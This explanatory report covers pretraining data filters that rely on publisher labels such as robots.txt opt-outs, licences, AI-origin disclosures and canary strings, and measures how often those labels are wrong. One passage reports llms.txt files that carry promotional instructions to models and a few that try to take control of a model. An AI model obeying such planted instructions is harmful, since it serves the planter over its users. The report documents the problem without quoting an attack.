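# Pretraining data filters that rely on publisher-supplied labels, and how they hold up when publishers mislabel

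## What are publisher-supplied labels, and how do pretraining filters use them?

A publisher-supplied label is a machine-readable statement by a publisher about its own content, such as a Creative Commons licence tag or a notice in a site's files that AI training is not allowed. The publisher is whoever controls the page or site, including a platform that writes such files for its customers. Companies that train language models use some of these labels to decide which web pages go into the training text. A filter that uses them this way is label-dependent, meaning its decision on a page can change when the publisher changes the label, even if the text stays the same. Such a filter takes little compute to run but is easy to fool, since a publisher who would gain from a different decision only has to edit a line of metadata.

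### From web crawl to training corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words, and much of that text comes from the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and cut it down. The core design of these pipelines is largely the same everywhere, according to *FLUX* (2026), which describes one of them, so a single outline covers most:

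1. A crawler fetches pages. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what crawlers should leave alone.
2. A parser strips out code and menus and leaves the body text.
3. Rule-based filters drop pages on crude measurements such as length, average word length and repetition, or because the address is on a blocklist.
4. A language identifier drops pages in languages the builder does not want.
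5. A quality classifier, usually a small model, scores each remaining page, and the builder sets a cut-off.
6. Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies share a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. For near-copies, builders use methods such as MinHash, which gives each page a signature that tends to match another page's signature in proportion to the wording they share.

The order of steps varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that deduplicated first, leaving 97 billion documents, and then attached quality signals and classifier scores to each. The builders required English web pages to clear a score threshold but applied no classifier-based filter to mathematics. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model for phones, whose builders ran the filters that needed the least compute early so that the more demanding steps had less to process.

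In this outline, only the crawl depends on anything the publisher declares. Text extraction then removes most of the other declarations. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with those behind four web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and finds that none of those four pipelines extracts page metadata. A licence tag or adult rating in the page header is therefore lost before the filters run, unless the builder goes back to the raw page.

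Filters against harmful content show the same pattern. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted the filters into eight strategies, including word lists, URL blocklists and toxicity classifiers. None of the eight relies on a publisher's rating of its own pages. They found no strategy mentioned in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, so it is mostly unknown whether or how the leading companies use labels in their own pipelines.

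### Four families of label

| Family | What the publisher declares | Example | Use in pretraining, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whether machines may crawl the page or train on it | `User-agent: PerplexityBot` followed by `Disallow: /` in robots.txt | In use, by crawlers and by some corpus builders |
| Licence | The terms of reuse | A link to a Creative Commons licence, marked `rel="license"` | In use for corpora limited to open licences |
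| Origin | Who or what made the content | An "AI-generated" mark, or a signed content credential in an image file | Mostly a proposal; common web pipelines discard page metadata |
| Sensitivity | That the content is adult, or should stay out of training | `<meta name="rating" content="adult">`, or a canary string | Ratings little used; canary filtering is up to each developer |

Permission labels are the largest and most developed family. Robots.txt dates from 1994, and *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) compares it with nine other mechanisms that extend or compete with it. One is TDMRep, a protocol from a World Wide Web Consortium community group. A site adopts it by publishing a small file in which `"tdm-reservation": 1` reserves the right to mine its text. Others sit in page headers, such as the `noai` directive that the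 art site DeviantArt introduced in 2022. IPTC (2025), the technical standards body of the news media, recommends that publishers use several of these at once, which suggests that publishers can't rely on any single one.

Publishers also use robots.txt to refuse training, but its rules are about fetching pages. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported that Google repeated this point in an October 2026 video, saying that the standard covers crawling and that what happens to the content afterwards is a separate matter. Google's own workaround is Google-Extended, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, describes as a product token. No crawler has that name, so Google still fetches the page for its search engine and uses the token to decide whether the text may train its Gemini models or support their answers.

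A licence label on a web page may apply to only part of the page. For instance, the page that carries Alissa Cooper's November 2026 article on training opt-outs links to a Creative Commons licence in the credit line of its illustration. A filter that applied any such licence to the whole page would treat the article as licensed too, even though no one had lied.

To filter sensitive material, dataset builders prefer third-party blocklists to publishers' own labels. The German phone model's team removed adult, phishing and malware sites with UT1, a blocklist that the University of Toulouse maintains. Text filters rarely use marks that record where content came from, and cryptographic marks of this kind are mainly used for images and video.

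### The state of the permission standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to replace this patchwork. Progress has been slow. According to the IETF summary of a later meeting, the group failed to reach consensus at last call, the stage at which it tries to declare a draft finished, and the chairs responded by paring back the contentious terms. The December 2025 version of the group's vocabulary (Keller and Thomson, 2025) was due to be sent for publication in August 2026. The September 2026 version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

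That draft defines three uses of a page. AI training means using the page to modify the learned parameters of a generative model. AI use means giving the page to such a model as input when the user did not supply it directly. Search means selecting pages and sending people to them. A publisher answers `y` or `n` for each use, as in `train-ai=n`, and a missing or malformed answer counts as unknown. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has nearly settled the definitions of training and search but still disagrees about AI use.

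Four companies have gone ahead without waiting. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for one shared robots.txt signal, which an Anthropic engineer set out the same day: Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, puts the name of a purpose where robots.txt normally has the name of a crawler. A site that wants to keep everything except its press kit out of training would write:

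```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, though Cooper expects that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make it a standard in practice. At the time of the announcement, no company had said it was reading the signal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reported that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and that Google plans to start in early 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises implementation "in the coming months". The network company Cloudflare has a rival scheme with the labels `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`. Tremante and Romm (2025) submitted it to the IETF as *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*, but the draft expired in April 2026.

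The switch to the new signal will itself create wrong labels. Microsoft currently treats the older page directives NoArchive and NoCache as opt-outs from AI use, but it will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Sites that use these directives and have not switched by then will lose their opt-out without having changed anything.

### Gate, training signal, tag

A developer can use a label as a gate, as a training signal or as a tag. For example, a developer who wants human prose might come across a site whose owner publishes a thousand machine-written product reviews and labels them all as human-written.

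A filter that uses the label as a gate keeps or rejects each document based directly on its label. If it keeps pages labeled as human-written, it will include the thousand falsely labeled reviews, but each false label causes only one wrong decision and doesn't affect the decision on any other page.

One line of robots.txt can label every page on a site. For Apertus, an open model from Swiss research institutions, that label also applies to older copies of the site. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the builders identified sites that block popular AI crawlers and removed those sites from every earlier crawl since 2013. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps this rule, so an opt-out this year also excludes previous crawls of the same address. Whoever controls a domain today can therefore remove from the training data text that an earlier owner published there and was happy to share.

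A filter can use the label to train a classifier, which then judges pages by their text. The thousand mislabeled reviews then serve as examples of human writing. Each review is still judged by its text, but the classifier learns to accept similar prose, including prose on sites that carry no label. The size of this effect depends on how much correctly labeled material resembles the reviews. Suppose a classifier scores a page by the share of similar training examples that are labeled human. One false label moves the score by 0.1 percentage points if there are 1,000 similar examples, but by 20 points if there are only five. Obscure subjects and small languages are therefore the most vulnerable, because they have fewer examples.

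Quality classifiers today mostly learn from reference text that the builder picks. GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia, books and a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The choice of examples matters a great deal. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters over five samples of about 100,000 web documents each and measured how much text mentioning named people was removed. A quality filter built around Wikipedia removed between 11% and 17% of it, depending on the group of people, while one built around the Reddit-linked pages removed between 33% and 45%. If publishers' labels supplied the examples, publishers would have partial control over what the filter removes.

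When a filter uses the label as a tag, it adds the label to the training text, for instance as a line at the top of the page, and doesn't drop any text because of it. A false label therefore doesn't change which texts are in the corpus, but it can change what the model learns to associate with the label. If a publisher labels machine-written reviews "human-written", the model trains on them as examples of what follows that label. Experiments are needed to show whether models rely on such labels enough for this to matter.

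### Labels that let text in and labels that keep it out

An inclusion label makes a filter more likely to keep a document. The usual example is an open licence, and another is `datatrainingallowed=yes` in a site file called trust.txt. An exclusion label is a request to drop the document or a marker that causes a filter to drop it. Examples are training opt-outs, adult ratings and canary strings.

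False open-licence labels and false exclusion labels come from different people and do different harm. Someone who wants text in a corpus, whether to advertise a product or to plant something, has a reason to claim an open licence. The developer then collects text it meant to avoid, perhaps copied from an owner who never agreed. A false exclusion label deprives the developer of text it could have used. It need not be malicious, and may come from a platform that opts out customers who never asked it to.

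A missing exclusion label can also mislead. If a filter drops text labeled "AI-generated", a publisher can leave the label off its machine-written pages, and the filter will treat them like any others even though the publisher has written nothing false.

The effect of a filter depends heavily on how the builder treats pages with no usable label. *Apertus 1.5* reports that for MINT-1T, a very large collection of images with text, a strict allow-list that kept only images from domains in its robots.txt database would have discarded roughly 96% of the collection. Dropping only the domains that had opted out removed roughly 2%. A builder who wants scale will therefore keep unlabelled pages, and most labels that permit inclusion then make little difference. They matter when the builder requires a licence. *Apertus 1.5* also excludes noncommercial, research-only and share-alike subsets of its data,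 so falsely claiming a freer licence would help get such data included.

Under Keller and Thomson's draft, when labels conflict, a single statement that disallows a use overrides any number that allow it, unless the developer has some other way to settle the matter. The draft states that "preferences are not a security mechanism" and that a developer often cannot tell who made a statement, since a robots.txt file implies only that the statement came from the server. Anyone who can write to the server can therefore shut a site out of training, whatever the people who wrote its pages want.

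### What the law requires

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content, Article 4(3) lists machine-readable means as an appropriate way to make the reservation. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations. As IPTC points out, the directive doesn't specify a protocol, so whether a given file or tag counts is open to argument. Most of the largest American and European model companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which, by Cooper's account, commits them to following machine-readable preferences.

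A developer does not have to trust an inclusion label, and may leave out a page that carries an open licence. The label can also be false, because a publisher may apply an open licence to material it has no right to license.

The United States has no equivalent duty, but labels can matter in court. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) argues that honouring robots.txt strengthens a fair-use defence but doesn't guarantee its success, and that ignoring an opt-out could count against the developer. The precedent is *Field v. Google* (2006), in which the court took into account that the plaintiff could have opted out.

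A cautious developer will therefore honour a doubtful opt-out, because leaving out one site loses little data and overriding a valid reservation could lead to a lawsuit. False exclusion labels therefore take effect more reliably than false inclusion labels, at least with developers who comply. Many crawlers do not comply, and Hutiri and colleagues cite studies in which bots complied less as the instructions became more restrictive, and some posed as other bots with wider access.

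### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random identifier that authors put in a document to mark it as unfit for training. The best-known one belongs to BIG-bench, a public suite of tests for language models. A test loses its value once a model has trained on the answers, so BIG-bench's files include the string. Developers can then search their training corpus for the string and drop every document that contains it.

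The string has an advantage over robots.txt because it is copied along with the text. BIG-bench is hosted on the code-hosting site GitHub, where any user can copy it to a new address, and other sites mirror GitHub. Blocking the original address does not block those copies. They still contain the string, which usually survives extraction because it is part of the body text.

A canary works only if the developer looks for it. No crawler skips a document because it contains one, and an ordinary quality filter treats the canary as a meaningless string in an otherwise good document. No law or standard gives canaries special status.

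A canary string does let people check afterwards whether a model has seen it. The identifier is 128 bits, far too long to guess, so a model that can recite it must have seen it. Users have found that a base version of GPT-4 and some Claude models can recite the BIG-bench string, while GPT-4o apparently cannot. The models that recite it may not have trained on the test questions, because web pages that discuss the canary sometimes quote it. But no strict filter can have covered their whole training corpus, since it would have removed those pages too. GPT-4o's failure to recite the string is weaker evidence, since a model can train on text without being able to repeat it.

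If developers did filter strictly, anyone could misuse the canary as an exclusion label, because the string is public. A publisher could paste it into pages that contain no test material to have them dropped, and a visitor could get somebody else's page dropped by leaving the string in a comment.

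## How accurate are the labels that publishers supply now?

Researchers have found many labels that are wrong, missing or set by someone other than the publisher, but little evidence so far that publishers mislabel pages to get past a filter. These measurements cover permission, origin and licence labels. Pretraining filters seldom use sensitivity labels, and the evidence on how accurate those labels are comes mainly from older web systems.

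Accuracy means something different for each family of labels. An origin label is accurate if it correctly describes how someone produced the text. A licence label is accurate if whoever applied it had the right to license the material. A permission label is accurate if it matches what the rightholder wants. No file on a server can establish that, so researchers check permission labels indirectly, by working out who wrote them or by comparing them with the site's other statements.

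The errors fall into four kinds:

- A careless error is a mistake by the publisher, such as a line that has gone out of date.
- An inherited error comes from a platform that wrote the label for its customers, or from a source that the publisher copied.
- An omission is the absence of a label that would have been true.
- A deliberate error is a label that the publisher knows to be false and expects to gain from.

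### Opt-outs that platforms set

In October 2026, Lawenda crawled the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). Of the 3,445,751 sites that answered, 45,837 (1.3%) carried an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. To find out who had written each opt-out, Lawenda compared the opt-out files with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies, and looked for identical files on several sites.

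Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. How many of a vendor's sites carry the opt-out depends heavily on whether the owner has to act:

| Vendor | Opt-out setting | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
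| Shoptet, a shop platform used mainly in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% in those three countries |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

Differences in what owners want are unlikely to explain a gap this large. A single platform can also change a country's opt-out rate quickly. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` appeared on 23 between a capture in August 2026 and one in September, which suggests a single software release. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

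Nobody knows how many of these inherited labels are wrong, because Lawenda did not survey the owners. About 1% of Shoptet shops carry a line that permits every use, so a few owners did change the setting. The low uptake of voluntary opt-outs suggests that most shopkeepers would not have opted out on their own, but it doesn't show that they object to the default. Whether a default counts as the rightholder's decision under EU law is also unsettled.

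The method is good at detecting opt-outs. When a language model labelled 300 of the sites without seeing the results, it agreed with Lawenda's classifier on 299. The list of sites is a bigger problem, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto a list made from its records. The Slovak registry publishes all its domains, so Lawenda could draw a random sample of 10,000 for comparison. Of the sampled sites that responded, 4.30% opted out, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample, so the 71% figure is too high for the Slovak web as a whole. The other countries' figures are probably too high as well.

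### Opt-outs with gaps

A publisher that wants to keep its pages out of training data usually has to name each crawler in robots.txt, and many lists are incomplete. Among the sites in Lawenda's data that opted out by naming crawlers, the share that also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. The rest block some AI companies' crawlers but leave their pages available to Common Crawl, whose archive many developers use as a source of training text.

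Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found the same problem on popular sites. They counted 5,880 conflicts in 582,281 robots.txt files between the rules for AI companies' own crawlers and the rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. They also found that FineWeb, which is built from Common Crawl, includes text from sites that restrict AI training. A conflict is not always an error, because some of these publishers may want to support a public archive while refusing OpenAI, but a publisher who had never heard of CCBot would write the same file.

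Publishers also leave gaps when they use one mechanism and not another. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* covers about 500 news publishers, of whom 194 block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Of those 194, 86% also block Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but only 4% have a TDMRep file. A developer who read only TDMRep files would conclude that almost none of them objected. A developer could also mistake the `noarchive` tag for an objection to AI training. Some sites set it years before AI training was an issue, and IPTC counts it separately because a publisher may have meant it only to control search-engine copies.

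Another mismatch arises when publishers forbid scraping in their terms of service but not in robots.txt. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions. In an English subset, 60% of the samples from the 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms of service forbid scraping. Yet among the samples from those domains whose robots.txt had a rule for all crawlers, only 3.9% came from sites where that rule blocked the whole site. Rules for named AI crawlers were much stricter. Among samples from sites whose robots.txt mentioned GPTBot, 93% came from sites that blocked it completely. Those rules don't apply to a person who downloads the images with an ordinary tool, because the tool doesn't use any of the listed names.

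The 60% figure needs careful interpretation because the terms belong to whichever company serves the image file, often a hosting service with no connection to the photographer. Few ordinary sites opt out of text mining or AI training in their terms of service. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites do.

Copyright notices are just as scattered. Lee and colleagues looked for them in captions, text inside the images and image metadata. They found 123,096 images with a notice in at least one of these places, and at most 747 with a notice in more than one. Checking only the captions would have found 10,585 of these images.

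*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found less disorder in the robots.txt files of 569 startup companies, read in October 2026. Eighteen sites blocked a training crawler, and 15 of those named the crawler, which suggests the block was deliberate, though a template can also contain a name. No file blocked an AI search crawler while declaring `search=yes`, but this is weak evidence of care because only 26 sites had a line of this type and only three blocked a search crawler. The team runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and the sample provides little evidence about publishers whose text is valuable for training.

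### Files that describe a policy the site does not have

Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models and other AI agents a short guide to the site. The file cannot allow or block a crawler, but some publishers write permissions into it anyway. Common Crawl collected 584,107 of these files for *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). About two thirds came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone supplied 41%, so a few companies write much of what publishers appear to declare, as they do with opt-outs.

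In 32 of the files, the publisher listed CCBot as denied. Common Crawl's staff fetched the robots.txt files of those sites in August 2026 and could check 31 of them. None blocked CCBot. Five explicitly allowed it, eleven closed only a few paths, and fifteen did not restrict it at all. In one llms.txt, a section describing the site's robots.txt "as of June 2026" listed CCBot as blocked, although the robots.txt did not mention it. These look like careless errors, since a publisher who wants to keep a crawler out gains nothing by putting the refusal where it has no effect.

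The figure of none out of 31 shows that such errors exist, but not what share of publishers who write a denial in llms.txt make them. Common Crawl had requested llms.txt only from sites that its crawler could already fetch, so a site that denied CCBot in both files would almost never have entered the sample.

The staff also searched the files for text meant to influence a model. They found promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the publisher's product, in 102 files, or about one in 5,700. Another ten files matched the most severe category, instructions that try to take control of the model. After reading these, the staff judged four to be genuine, and all four appeared to come from technically skilled people making a point or a joke. The search used word lists designed to avoid false alarms, so the true numbers could be higher.

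### Text that nobody marks as AI-generated

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. They ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram classed about 5% as AI-generated and 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

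The team then checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven authors disclosed that they had used AI, and 94% of the publishers disclosed nothing. Two newspapers had public policies that forbid AI-generated content. A filter that relied on the authors' disclosures would have caught 3.5% of these articles. A pretraining filter would probably catch even fewer, because the disclosures are written for readers and adding a machine-readable mark takes an extra step.

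These results depend on the detector, Pangram, and at least one of the study's authors is affiliated with its maker, Pangram Labs. To estimate false alarms, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, false alarms would make up only about 1% of the flagged news articles, or roughly two of the 200. In a test on 1,000 articles, a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98.4% of Pangram's human verdicts but only 78.4% of its AI verdicts. The researchers attribute most of that disagreement to how the two tools treat mixed text.

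Many of these omissions may be innocent. Publishers can't disclose AI use they don't know about, and much of it seems to come from outside contributors. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but 0.7% of other articles, and most of the flagged opinion writers were not full-time journalists. One article that Pangram classed as human-written included an apparently AI-generated quotation that someone had probably supplied to the reporter. Even an honest publisher can't accurately label mixed articles, which make up 43% of those flagged, as either "AI-generated" or "human-written".

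### Licences that the publisher had no right to give

Licence laundering happens when someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence that its owner never granted. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes it as a common pitfall in building a corpus of openly licensed text. Suppose a fan site copies a novelist's short stories and puts a Creative Commons licence in its footer. A program can easily find and read the licence, but nothing in the file shows that the novelist never agreed to it. The person who runs the site may not know that the licence is invalid, and anyone who copies the stories and the licence from there repeats the error.

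Corpus builders disagree about how far to trust publisher-supplied labels. YouTube lets people mark their uploads with a Creative Commons licence, and a dataset called YouTube Commons collects transcripts of about two million videos marked this way. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes the dataset. Kandpal and colleagues left it out because they were not confident that the rightholders had applied the licences. Instead, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand, looking for ones that publish their own material.

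Some licences are genuine but cover only part of the page, like the one on the illustration in Cooper's article. Corpus builders usually find licensed pages by searching each page's code for a link to a Creative Commons licence, which picks up these pages too. *Common Corpus* gives the example of blogs where every photo or post has its own licence. To reduce these errors, Kandpal and colleagues manually reviewed the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text and kept only those where all the content was licensed. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a related corpus that records where on the page each licence appeared, so users can filter out doubtful cases. Neither method would reliably expose the fan site, whose licence appears to cover everything on it.

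There seems to be no published error rate for Creative Commons labels on ordinary web pages. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a dataset of about 260 million such pages and reports that its builders were still studying how accurate their licence detection was. Better figures exist for datasets and models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and for the software built from them on GitHub.

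*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and an application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still carried a definite licence 88.8% of the time. Share-alike terms require anyone who adapts a work to pass on the same terms, but of the chains that began with such terms, 4.7% still had them at the application. For permissive licences, which allow almost any use, the figure was 95.1%.

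Most of the errors therefore make material look freer than it is. A developer who put a permissive licence on everything without looking would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove intent. Not every change of label is an error, since the law is unsettled on whether a model must carry the terms of its training data. The sample is also limited, because only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the rest could be labelled more or less accurately.

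Even a correct label may not be enough to rely on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked datasets labelled with one of three popular permissive licences. These licences require the full licence text and a copyright notice to accompany the work. The text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. Most of these omissions are probably careless, as the rightholder may well have meant to grant the licence and just not added the file.

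### Truthful labels can also skew a corpus

A corpus can get worse even if every label in it is accurate, because the publishers who opt out differ from those who don't. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when the shares were 23% and about 5%.

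If a corpus builder dropped every site that blocks at least one AI crawler, a rule much like the one Apertus uses, 1,271 of the 3,179 reputable sites with a robots.txt file would remain, as would 448 of the 493 misinformation sites. Misinformation sites would rise from 13% of the sample to 26%. The effect on a real corpus could be larger or smaller, because this sample does not represent the whole web and some sites publish far more text than others. Later filters may also remove some of the misinformation.

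Popularity might explain part of the difference. Reputable news sites tend to be more popular, and popular sites opt out more often. On Lawenda's lists, sites in the Tranco popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. To test this explanation, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the rankings of the reputable and misinformation sites that shut out AI crawlers. The two groups looked similar down to about rank 10,000 and then diverged. Of the 14 misinformation sites in the top 10,000 that the team could reach, ten placed no restriction on AI crawlers. They conclude that popularity alone doesn't account for the difference. The check is rough, because only 45 misinformation sites shut out an AI crawler and the comparison doesn't adjust for a site's size or how it makes money.

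The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is also smaller when sites block crawlers directly. When the team requested each site's homepage under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. For an older Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Some misinformation sites evidently turn crawlers away without saying so in robots.txt. A builder who uses robots.txt to filter pages from an existing archive would miss those refusals.

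### Which errors are strategic?

An error is strategic if the publisher chose it to gain something. Most of the permission errors aren't strategic. An outdated llms.txt or an opt-out that omits CCBot works against the publisher who wrote it. Platforms choose their default opt-outs deliberately, but there is no evidence that they do so to deceive anyone, and the shop owner may not have made a choice at all. The 102 promotional llms.txt files are strategic, but they contain instructions to a model rather than false labels.

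Undisclosed AI writing is more suspicious, because publishers have a reason to hide it. In one survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. One outlet in the newspaper audit was entirely AI-generated and published under the names of invented reporters, which is hard to explain as an oversight. For the other newspapers, this motive is only a possibility, and Russell and colleagues expressly draw no conclusions about anyone's intent. If newspapers are hiding their use of AI, they are hiding it from readers, and there is no sign that they were trying to influence a training corpus.

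The clearest case of a false licence label is Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. It circulated under the permissive MIT licence, although the rightholders had granted nothing. Even in this case, the record doesn't show why someone applied the label. Nobody has measured how often people apply open licences to text they know they don't own.

The low rate of proven deception doesn't reliably predict what publishers would do if labels mattered more. So far, publishers have rarely gained anything from a false label, because most pretraining pipelines discard page metadata and few AI systems read llms.txt. In a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, cited by Common Crawl, 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests.

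## What happened when earlier web systems relied on self-declared labels?

Older web systems give better evidence of how publishers behave when a label affects them. From the mid-1990s, browsers, search engines and shoppers relied at times on what sites declared about themselves. Thousands of sites made false declarations when doing so benefited them immediately, but few publishers labeled their pages at all when they had little reason to lie.

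### P3P: privacy codes that got cookies past a browser

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a World Wide Web Consortium standard for privacy policies that browsers could read. In its compact form, a site sent a row of short codes with a cookie, the small file a site stores in a visitor's browser. For example, `TEL` meant that the company might use the data for telemarketing, and `NOI` meant that it kept no information identified with the visitor. The standard required sites to write the codes in good faith and also publish a full policy.

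Starting with version 6, which Microsoft released in 2001, Internet Explorer used the codes to decide whether to accept cookies. This mattered most for third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site's owner, such as an advertising network. By default, the browser rejected a third-party cookie if it arrived with no code, or if the code indicated that the company collected personal details without offering a choice. When the browser rejected a cookie, part of the site could break or the company could lose data. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, reports that some companies adopted P3P to look like leaders on privacy, but most did so to stop the browser from blocking their cookies.

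In August 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected the codes of 33,139 sites for *Token Attempt* (2010), most of them from the records of a privacy-oriented search engine. A program found nonexistent codes, missing required codes or contradictory codes on 11,176 of the sites (34%). The researchers call this a lower bound because the program couldn't detect false statements in correctly formed code.

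Some errors were innocent mistakes by administrators, who wrote `OPT` for `OTP` or misunderstood a definition. Others came from hosting companies. Sites on a single host, Tripod, accounted for 23% of the faulty policies.

The best evidence of evasion is that sites copied codes from each other's advice. Leon and colleagues searched the web for the most common policies in their data and traced two of them to pages that explained how to get past the filter. They also found very large companies sending codes that described nothing:

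| Policy sent | Who sent it | What it declared |
|---|---|---|
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 sites, following advice on Microsoft's own support site | Nothing about which data the site collected or how long it kept them |
| `NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM` | 4,360 sites, following a post on a blog of the publisher O'Reilly | A full set of practices, including that the site kept no information identified with the visitor |
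| `DSP LAW` | Facebook in 2010 | Only that there were ways to settle privacy disputes |
| `AMZN` | Amazon in 2010 | Nothing, because the code doesn't exist |
| "This is not a P3P policy!" and a link | Google in 2012 | Nothing that a browser could interpret |

Internet Explorer's default filter accepted all five because it only checked for matches on a list of unacceptable code combinations, and an invented word could never match.

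The O'Reilly policy is the hardest of these for a filter to catch, because it has no formal errors. Leon and colleagues did not count it in their 34%. They looked for the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. They found no policy for 15 sites, policies that did not mention cookies for five, and policies inconsistent with the code for ten. If the code was wrong on all 4,360 sites that used it, 47% of the sites in the study were sending a faulty or false policy.

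Many of these administrators may not have known they were making a false statement. One of the 30 sites belonged to Harvard's economics department. Microsoft had offered its version as a fix for people whose pages broke because the browser wrongly treated part of the page as third-party content. They could paste in the line without learning what it meant. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the made-up codes, which Cranor considers clearly meant to get around the browser.

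About 98% of the faulty policies passed the filter, as did more than 99% of the policies without detectable errors. So by 2010 the filter did little more than check whether a site had sent a policy.

Defending Google in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone called P3P a "self-declaration" protocol and argued that a modern website could not practically comply with it. This argument has some merit. Cranor thinks that Internet Explorer would probably have blocked Facebook's third-party cookies if the company had translated its real policy into P3P, partly because the compact format could overstate how a company used data. An honest site could therefore have its cookies blocked when a site that sent a meaningless policy would not.

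Regulators did little. Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies* reported that the British privacy regulator had asked Google for an explanation, but Cranor wrote at the end of 2012 that no regulator had announced an investigation of any site over a deceptive P3P policy.

Microsoft later added an optional, stricter filter. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes a setting that rejected any policy containing an undefined code. It would have blocked Amazon's `AMZN` and Google's sentence, but apparently not the two copied policies, which consist entirely of real codes. Microsoft eventually removed the feature from Windows 10, according to its documentation page *MSIEPrivacySettings element*.

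### The keywords meta tag

Publishers used the keywords meta tag, a list of words invisible to readers, to declare what a page was about. If a search engine trusted the list, a publisher could get a page shown for unrelated searches. Google (2009) gives the example of Bob, a business owner who copies words from a competitor's keywords and adds the competitor's name, AliceCo.

In the same post, Google said the tag had no effect on its web rankings. It had ignored the tag for years because publishers abused it so often. Google gave no figures, so this case shows less than P3P does about how many publishers cheated.

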